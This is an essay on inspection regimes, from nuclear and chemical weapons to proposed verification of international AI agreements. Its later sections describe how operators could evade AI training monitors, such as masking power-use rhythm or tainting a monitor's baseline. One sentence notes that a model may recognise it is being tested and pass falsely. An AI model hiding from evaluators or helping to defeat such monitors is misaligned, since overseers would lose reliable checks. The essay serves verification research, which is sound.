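Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, check seals and camera recordings, and compare the results with the state's accounts. In states with an additional protocol, they can also visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

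Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. A particle can show how highly the uranium was enriched, even after the equipment is gone. The samples carry codes instead of country names, which protects the state's secrets and makes it harder for a laboratory to favor any country.

The agency buys satellite images from commercial companies. Since countries can buy them too, the agency can discuss them more openly than images from a spy satellite.

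**Intelligence from members.** The agency's statute asks members to pass on information they think would help. The agency can use a tip to decide where to look and then rely on what it finds there.

North Korea was an early test of combining international inspections with national intelligence. In 1992 it declared that it had produced less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated several operations, and American satellite images showed two places where North Korea might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the agency showed the images to its board in a closed meeting. The images were more believable because the samples had already contradicted North Korea's account, and the board demanded access to the two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

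The agency has also checked intelligence from a state with a clear stake in the outcome. In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented records of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* describes them as 55,000 pages and thousands of computer files, which Netanyahu said Israeli agents had taken from a building in Tehran. That September he identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Iran had removed containers from the site that year, but inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. Other countries could then rely on the agency's own samples as well as Netanyahu's word.

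### The forged Niger documents

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA had asked Washington for its evidence, and in early February the agency received copies of letters that appeared to show a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year.

The agency's staff compared the letters with public records and with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and they questioned Iraqi officials. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited Niger's constitution of 1965, although a newer one was in force. On March 7, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

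The agency could expose the forgery because it had the letters themselves. If Washington had given it only a summary, the source would have been better protected, but nobody could have noticed the wrong signature. The British government said its claim rested on other intelligence, which it did not share with the agency because a foreign service had supplied it.

The American-led invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke, but his finding showed that the agency would publicly reject evidence from its most powerful member. A government that later doubted the agency's independence on Iran had at least this example to consider.

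Rejecting bad evidence does less to protect an agency's reputation if other material leaks before anyone has checked it. In November 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a graph that supposedly came from Iranian research on a nuclear explosion. Physicists soon found a large error in it. The Carnegie Endowment warned that such leaks could seriously damage the IAEA's technical and political credibility.

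### American spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and much of its equipment, and several gave it intelligence. From 1996 the commission intercepted Iraqi communications itself, with American, British and Israeli help, to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons.

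American newspapers reported in 1999, citing US officials and documents, that American intelligence had used inspection teams and their monitoring equipment for about three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the commission's leaders. The US government said publicly that its aim had been to help the inspectors. Helping them was hard to separate from spying for other purposes, because the Iraqi units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted message could help both an inspector and someone planning to attack Hussein.

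Scott Ritter, a former American inspector, was among those who made the more serious charge that the United States used this information to choose targets when it and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. The targets included security organizations close to Saddam, which is consistent with the charge but does not prove it, since the United States had other sources.

For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly to obstruct them, and the reports made its complaints much harder to dismiss. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years. A new commission replaced the old one and made its inspectors UN employees. Its chairman, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to go only from governments to the inspectors. This protected the inspectors' reputation but gave governments less reason to help, since they received nothing in return.

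### Iran's break with the nuclear agency

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. On July 2 Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's remaining inspectors left Iran two days later.

Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to prepare the attack by passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Iranian media published documents that supposedly proved this, but no independent investigation has confirmed it. Israel had other ways to learn the names. In his 2018 presentation of the stolen archive, for instance, Netanyahu named the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was killed two years later.

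Other parts of Iran's complaint have more support. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* notes that the agency's published reports on Iran drew partly on intelligence from Israel and other countries. Journalists also often obtain the agency's restricted reports soon after it sends them to member states. But in May 2025 the agency reported conclusive evidence that Iran had itself collected and analyzed some of the agency's highly confidential documents.

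In September 2025, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed in Cairo on steps toward new inspections. Iran ended that agreement in November, after the agency's board demanded a prompt account of its enriched uranium. By then, inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed enrichment sites. They could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the agency had recorded in June.

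Iran's accusations had consequences whether or not they were true. A state that has been bombed after an inspection report has a strong reason to suspect inspectors of gathering information for its attackers. States with something to hide also have a good excuse to make this accusation. An agency can investigate its staff and publish its findings, but it will struggle to prove that no list ever leaked.

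### How chemical inspectors protect trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, so the treaty requires the organization that carries it out to "take every precaution" to protect confidential information (quoted in Carnegie and Carson).

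An annex sets out how the organization protects secret information. A state marks the sensitivity of the information it submits, and staff see only what they need for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organization's head investigates suspected breaches and can lift an employee's legal immunity in serious cases. A separate commission settles disputes between members. Under the annex, however, the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose secret is leaked may receive no compensation.

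Inside a plant, "managed access" lets the host hide what inspectors do not need to see. When another member has demanded the inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off screens, and ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden part contains nothing forbidden. The inspectors' instrument for analyzing samples can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only whether a chemical on an agreed list is present, so inspectors can check for a nerve agent without learning anything about a new pesticide.

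Inspectors have visited industrial sites thousands of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that companies can tolerate its rules. Surprise inspections demanded by one member of another are a harder case and remain largely untested, because no member requested one in the treaty's first 28 years. Governments also protected themselves when joining. The United States Senate, for example, insisted that no sample taken on American territory go to a foreign laboratory.

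Outsiders may try to steal information that inspectors hold. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organization was then analyzing the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England.

### What an AI agency would hold

Several proposals would create a similar body for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that members follow them, and help countries share in the benefits. At first it could compare companies' public statements with the findings of testing institutes. Later it could monitor data centers remotely and perhaps send auditors to them. Belfield acknowledges that this raises the same information-security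 problem as nuclear inspections, and calls for pilot projects to find methods that do not reveal too much.

The more an international agency has to check, the more secret information it will need. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several kinds of checks, ranging from countries reporting on themselves to reviews of national rules to inspections of large data centers. Self-reports could be mostly public, but an inspector in a data center might see a company's unreleased work.

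One possible division keeps the most dangerous material out of the agency's hands:

| Information | What the agency would keep | Who could exploit a leak |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | Notices, with attack details in a restricted file | Criminals, until the victim fixes the weakness |
| Planned training runs | Start dates and approximate size | Competitors and rival governments |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Conclusions; the testing institute keeps the full results | Rival governments and weapon makers |
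| Intelligence about hidden projects | Notes by a few cleared staff; the supplier keeps the originals | The accused state |
| Model weights | Nothing | Anyone able to run the model |

Even the date a company will start training can be valuable, because a competitor could use it to time its own release. Belfield imagines one testing institute telling another that a company will begin training on September 1. Thurnherr's tiers for testing institutes let a trusted ally receive model weights. The table is stricter because the agency would have many more members.

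The Niger letters show that documents are harder to authenticate when the supplier keeps the originals. Staff who can only read a document in a foreign embassy may be unable to compare its letterhead with others or consult a colleague who would recognize a wrong signature. The agency could insist on time and technical tools to examine the original, and give less weight to anything it could not examine.

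Managed access would be harder in AI than in chemistry. A chemical inspector can look for substances on a list, but no comparable list exists for dangerous training methods. To judge whether a training run is dangerous, an inspector may need to understand the method that the company most wants to hide. An inspector who learned that method could explain it to someone else in a few minutes. Technical checks on chips and training could reduce what inspectors need to see, but the agency would still have to trust its staff to keep secrets.

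### Staff and protection from leaks

The Iraqi case is a strong argument against borrowing inspectors from governments. An AI agency would do better with its own employees on long contracts, whose careers did not depend on returning to a ministry or spy service. It would need engineers who understand frontier models, most of whom work for developers or could earn far more by doing so. Banning staff from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation to sell secrets, but the agency would have to compensate them for it.

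People who work for an international agency are not necessarily loyal to it. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet citizen and one of the UN's most senior officials, secretly worked for the CIA until he defected in 1978. Chinese law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence work. To reduce the risk of spying, members could reject particular inspectors in advance, as they can under the nuclear and chemical agreements. The agency could also record who opens each file and send inspectors in pairs from different countries, so that a spy would have to deceive a colleague as well as the host.

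Hacking may be a larger danger than leaks, which Carnegie and Carson found in interviews were rare at the bodies they studied. One official told them that members of his organization expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but that the systems were still useful because they kept everyone else out. This is much less reassuring for AI, because the states best able to break in are also the ones whose developers are competing. An AI agency would therefore need to hold little information, keep its most sensitive files off any network, and destroy those files when a case closed.

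Companies would also want compensation if these protections failed. An AI treaty, unlike the chemical one, could create a fund, paid for by members, to compensate developers that lose secrets through the agency. This would give members a financial reason to insist on good security. The amounts would be hard to settle, because a company could rarely prove that a competitor had used a leaked idea rather than finding it independently.

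The agency would also have to decide when to keep a true finding quiet. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a rule, because states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. News that one country had hidden a large training run might lead others to start their own. The agency could first give the accused state a short deadline to explain or stop. If the agency stayed silent after that, other members would have reason to think it was protecting a violator.

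### Allies only, or China as well

A body limited to American allies would be easier to start. Belfield would build it from the existing network of testing institutes, and many of the governments involved already share intelligence. The US government would be more willing to show evidence to a staff without Chinese or Russian members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that work on urgent risks may have to begin with smaller groups of like-minded states or states at the frontier of AI, because broad membership slows decisions.

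Belfield also proposes that only countries whose AI regulation the agency has certified be allowed to import advanced chips. Most countries cannot make such chips, so they would have a strong incentive to get certified. China, which already faces American chip controls, could see the proposal as a way to make those controls permanent.

An allied agency could not inspect Chinese developers. It could publish conclusions about them based largely on American intelligence, but Beijing would dismiss these, and some governments outside the alliance would struggle to decide whom to believe. The agency's members would also have little reason to report on one another, so nearly all of its tips would be about non-members. If both the United States and China belonged, neither would be impartial, but each would have a motive to report the other's violations, so the agency would receive tips about both.

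*International Institutions for Advanced AI* also warns that a club may find it harder to bring in other countries later. The IAEA avoided this problem in 1957 by including both the United States and the Soviet Union. But they agreed mainly on inspecting other countries, and the agency never had the right to inspect their weapons programs. An AI agency would have to inspect its two most powerful members from the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since its inspectors checked the destruction of American and Russian stockpiles. Such checks have limits, however, as Britain and its allies concluded that Russia had kept a secret nerve-agent program, which Russia denies.

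The best arrangement for now is probably two bodies holding different kinds of information. The wider body would include China and could begin with incident notices, contact points and agreed reporting standards, where a leak would do limited harm. It could take on more as its members saw how it handled this information. The IAEA also started with a narrow remit, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The other body would keep intelligence about hidden projects among allies, who could send the wider body a question without revealing why they were asking. If an American satellite found an undeclared data center in China, for example, the wider body might ask Beijing about ten sites, only one of which was under suspicion.

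## Verification: checking claims that cannot be taken on trust

An inspector who sees enough of a military base to rule out banned weapons may also see how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. AI agreements would face the same problem, because the records that show whether a developer broke a rule also show how it builds its models.

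### Why states refuse inspections

Two rivals that finish an arms race level with each other could have saved the money by agreeing not to start. Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree, is incomplete, because a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would notice cheating at once, and the deal would not depend on trust or on anyone's intentions.

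A deal's inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how deterring cheating can conflict with keeping the inspecting state in the deal. Suppose a state that arms secretly gains 6 if undetected and loses 4 if detected. If the chance of detection is τ, cheating has no expected gain when 6(1 − τ) ≤ 4τ, so τ must be at least 0.6. The deal is worth 10 to the inspecting state. Breaking it, by attacking or returning to the arms race, is worth 4 + 8τ, which rises with τ because closer monitoring exposes more weaknesses. The inspecting state therefore keeps the deal if τ is at most 0.75, and any τ between 0.6 and 0.75 meets both conditions. If inspections expose more, so that breaking the deal is worth 4 + 12τ, the upper limit falls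 to 0.5 and no level of monitoring meets both.

States don't have to take each other's claims on trust when they can check them on their own. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, where limits would have required inspections. The British government opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its military stocks were.

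Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main example of a deal that inspections made impossible. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was one of the units that had concealed weapons and also guarded him. The United States was then helping his opponents to overthrow him, and on captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

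Coe and Vaynman dispute two other explanations of Iraq's behavior. A common one is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, but they cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this. Another is that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had none. They answer that American-led investigators established this after the invasion, at a small cost compared with the war. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, and no government would willingly give a rival the same access.

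A broader objection, made in Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before they can settle verification. Earlier scholars also blamed domestic politics for the failure to reach agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks win the domestic argument because any inspections both sides can accept are too weak to be reassuring. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to a New Books Network summary, her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

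Better-designed inspections can also ease the conflict. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized they could not let Soviet inspectors do the same in American factories. The 1987 missile treaty used a narrower check. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles. Many proposals for AI are attempts to find an equivalent of that sensor.

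### What makes AI hard to inspect

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections are most dangerous when the banned activity is easy to mistake for a permitted one and takes place close to other secrets. Both are true of AI. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

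A sensor at a factory gate can tell missiles apart by their physical properties. However, a verifier may need the training code, data and weights to confirm how a developer trained an AI model, and a rival that copied these would have the model.

The scale of frontier AI makes the task easier, because training takes thousands of expensive chips and several months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, consider only work of this size. They divide verification into four questions:

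- Did the developer do the work it declared, in the way it declared?
- Does that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work?
- Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared?

A party that wants to cheat will look for the violation least likely to be caught. If a verification system would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, the party will build a hidden data center, and the system as a whole will be only 20 percent effective.

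Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Several layers together are harder to defeat because they have different weaknesses.

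| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Factory and sales records, inspectors' counts | Where chips are and who owns them | Smuggle chips, or hide those made before counting began |
| Data center inspection | Physical access, cameras | Confirmation that declared chips are present | Run banned work on the declared chips |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Meter readings, images | Size of a site and a rough idea of its work | Disguise the pattern of power use |
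| Re-running logged work | Code, data, saved results | A match or a mismatch | Leave the job out of the log |
| Sealed evaluation | Encrypted model and tests | A score, or a pass or fail | Submit a different model, or break the seal |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff members' accounts | Leads for investigators | Use a small, loyal team |

### Counting chips and watching data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the chips, and secret data centers are becoming harder to find as developers get better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to check that none leave.

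Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could answer from somewhere else. Such features also require trust in the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in chips the company sold to China.

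Satellites can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what its chips compute. For known sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting what the chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything outside the group. The chips could still send text to customers, but they could not efficiently exchange with other groups the much larger amounts of data needed to train a big model.

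### Reading the power meter

When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the data center's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

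They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only varying the amount of work greatly from one step to the next succeeded. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale training, the method also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

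The study did not include a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so a verifier that used it every day at 100 honest data centers would get about 37 false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues suggest responding first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation if necessary, and only later with a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

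An experiment on real hardware followed in November. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the chip doing permitted work, such as answering prompts, and had software flag anything that looked different. This avoids guessing how an operator might disguise training. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

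The monitor's weak point was the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to ensure that the operator does no training during the recording. The test also used a small model on a single chip and did not include an opponent who adapted to the monitor.

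### Re-running a sample of the work

A power reading gives away little about a model, but it cannot confirm which model a developer trained or on what data. To let a verifier check this, the developer can keep a log of its jobs, with the code, data and results at regular intervals. The verifier repeats a random sample of the jobs and compares the results with those in the log.

Checking claims against secret data requires computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. The machines can process large amounts of secret data but output only a short verdict.

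The developer might rewrite its log before the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only a design, that would record a hash of all data entering or leaving a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later have to show that its log matches the recorded hashes.

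Repeating a computation honestly can also give slightly different results, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that allows for these differences when models are answering users. By comparing 5,000 to 10,000 tokens at a time, the method can reliably detect that a provider has not run the model as declared. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines this method with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes the results, including failures.

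The verifier does not have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the logged jobs is false and the verifier re-runs *n* jobs chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false job is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 percent of the jobs in a log are false and the verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false job is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent. This chance is almost the same whether the log contains 100,000 jobs or ten million. If only one job in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the verifier needs about 3,000 re-runs to get back to 95 percent.

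The formula assumes that re-running a falsely recorded job always exposes it. If a skilled cheat could fake records that passed half the time, 300 re-runs would have a 78 percent chance of catching a violation that involved 1 percent of jobs. Jobs also differ in size. One banned training run could be a single entry among 10,000 small ones, and a random sample of 300 entries would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. The verifier should therefore sample in proportion to computing time, so that a job that used 1 percent of the chips' hours has a 1 percent chance of being picked in each draw.

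The verifier cannot find a job that the developer never logged by sampling the log. If every entry in the log is true, *f* is zero and the verifier will catch nothing, however many jobs it repeats. To look for missing jobs, the verifier has to compare the log with how much work the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 6 million, power readings can help show whether the chips were idle for the remaining 1.2 million.

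Re-running a developer's logged work does not account for undeclared chips. A developer could keep an accurate log at one site and train a banned model at another, so this check is only useful alongside a good inventory of chips.

### Testing a sealed model

Suppose an agreement allows a model's release only if the model fails a test of weapons knowledge. The developer does not want to hand over the model, and the verifier does not want to hand over the test. The test might contain dangerous information, and seeing it would let the developer train the model to give harmless answers.

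Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, can let one party test another's model without either seeing the other's material. One side encrypts the model, the other encrypts the test, and both send them to a chip that will run only a program they have both read. The program gives the model the test and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Harack thinks governments and companies could already use the approach widely for commercial models.

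Harack would not rely on the chips' built-in security if the United States or China were trying hard to break in, because companies designed these chips to withstand ordinary commercial threats. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Software updates cannot fix the flaws that are in the hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

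For the most sensitive models, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both governments would guard. The developer would record hashes while training or running its model, and these would later show whether the model it brought for testing was the same one. Even a perfectly sealed evaluation can give a false pass if the questions are poor or if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

### Asking the staff

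Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology and can help with all four of Baker and colleagues' questions. Their value depends largely on how many people know about a violation. If 200 people knew and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A government that punishes informants or chooses loyal staff can lower these chances.

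Iraq shows that informants can be both useful and misleading. Parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological weapons program remained hidden for years until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Later another Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States presented to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Verifiers should therefore use informants' reports to decide where to inspect, as the IAEA does with tips.

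### The experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once tested verification tools together before either would accept a treaty as binding. In 1974 they had signed an agreement limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, largely because the two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet government preferred to measure the shock waves at distant earthquake stations. The Reagan administration wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the explosion crushed it, which meant sending foreign technicians to a nuclear test site.

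The Joint Verification Experiment let both sides try both methods. On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada. On September 14, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that provided for both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

The experiment replaced an argument about what instruments could do with measurements both sides had made themselves, and it showed each government what hosting the other's technicians would involve. It did not create the political will for a treaty, since relations had already improved and the two countries had signed their missile treaty the year before.

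The United States and China could do something similar for AI without first agreeing on any limit. Each could set up a small group of chips with no secret models on it. Engineers from the other country would attach their meters, and the hosts would try to hide a training run from them. Both sides would learn which disguises work. They would have to keep any weaknesses in the tools secret from others who might cheat, but neither would have to expose a frontier model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) observes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. If so, early tests could make governments more willing to negotiate, which partly answers Perry World House's objection.

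### The draft treaty of November 2025

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have shown how much information a strict agreement might require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. Information would reach the coalition in several steps:

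1. Members report their AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies look for missing ones, using sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored facility. Inspectors at first have continuous physical access.
3. Developers get approval for any training run that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and the coalition monitors it. Larger runs are banned.
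4. Officials interview researchers and take reports from whistleblowers to check that nobody is doing banned research.

The United States and China would also continue to gather their own intelligence, with the coalition's support, so that neither had to rely entirely on a shared body.

The treaty's limits on computing are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the maximum allowed. A group of sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the banned level. But 100 such groups, each small enough to avoid monitoring, could together reach the banned level in about two weeks if their owners found an efficient way to connect them. The treaty therefore depends heavily on tracking individual chips.

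The ban on research would be even harder to check, because a few people can develop a better training method without using many chips. Interviewers who knew enough to recognize a banned idea would also learn it in the process.

Continuous access to data centers is much broader than the narrow sensor at the missile factory, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could leak sensitive information. They consider that risk better than a race that could end in human extinction. Governments that shared this fear would value the deal more. In the numerical example above, if the deal were worth 14 instead of 10, the inspecting state would keep it at monitoring levels up to 0.83, even where inspections exposed a lot. The plan therefore depends on Washington and Beijing both being very afraid of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

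### How much trust verification still requires

A clean report is stronger evidence of compliance when the verification system catches most cheats. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is complying. If the system catches 80 percent of cheats and never accuses an honest state, a clean report raises that estimate to 83 percent, above the two-thirds needed for cooperation in the earlier example from Kydd's model. If the system catches only 20 percent, the estimate rises to 56 percent, which is still too low for the government to cooperate.

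Both sides also have to trust the equipment. A sensor could contain a hidden transmitter, and an operator could tamper with it. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, open designs that both governments examine, and taking random samples apart to check that nobody has added anything. Each government can then rely on its own engineers instead of its rival, but only if those engineers understand the device completely. That is much easier with a power meter than with an AI chip that has billions of transistors.

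Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. They think physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so verification could begin sooner if governments wanted it. But that would put more foreign inspectors in data centers and require more trust that they would not pass on what they saw.

Finally, a government has to believe that somebody will act when a check finds cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States often keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the negotiating process. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defense. The United States stayed in the treaty, although the Soviet government denied the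 violation until 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never gone into operation. The delay did little harm in that case, but a developer could train several generations of AI models in six years.
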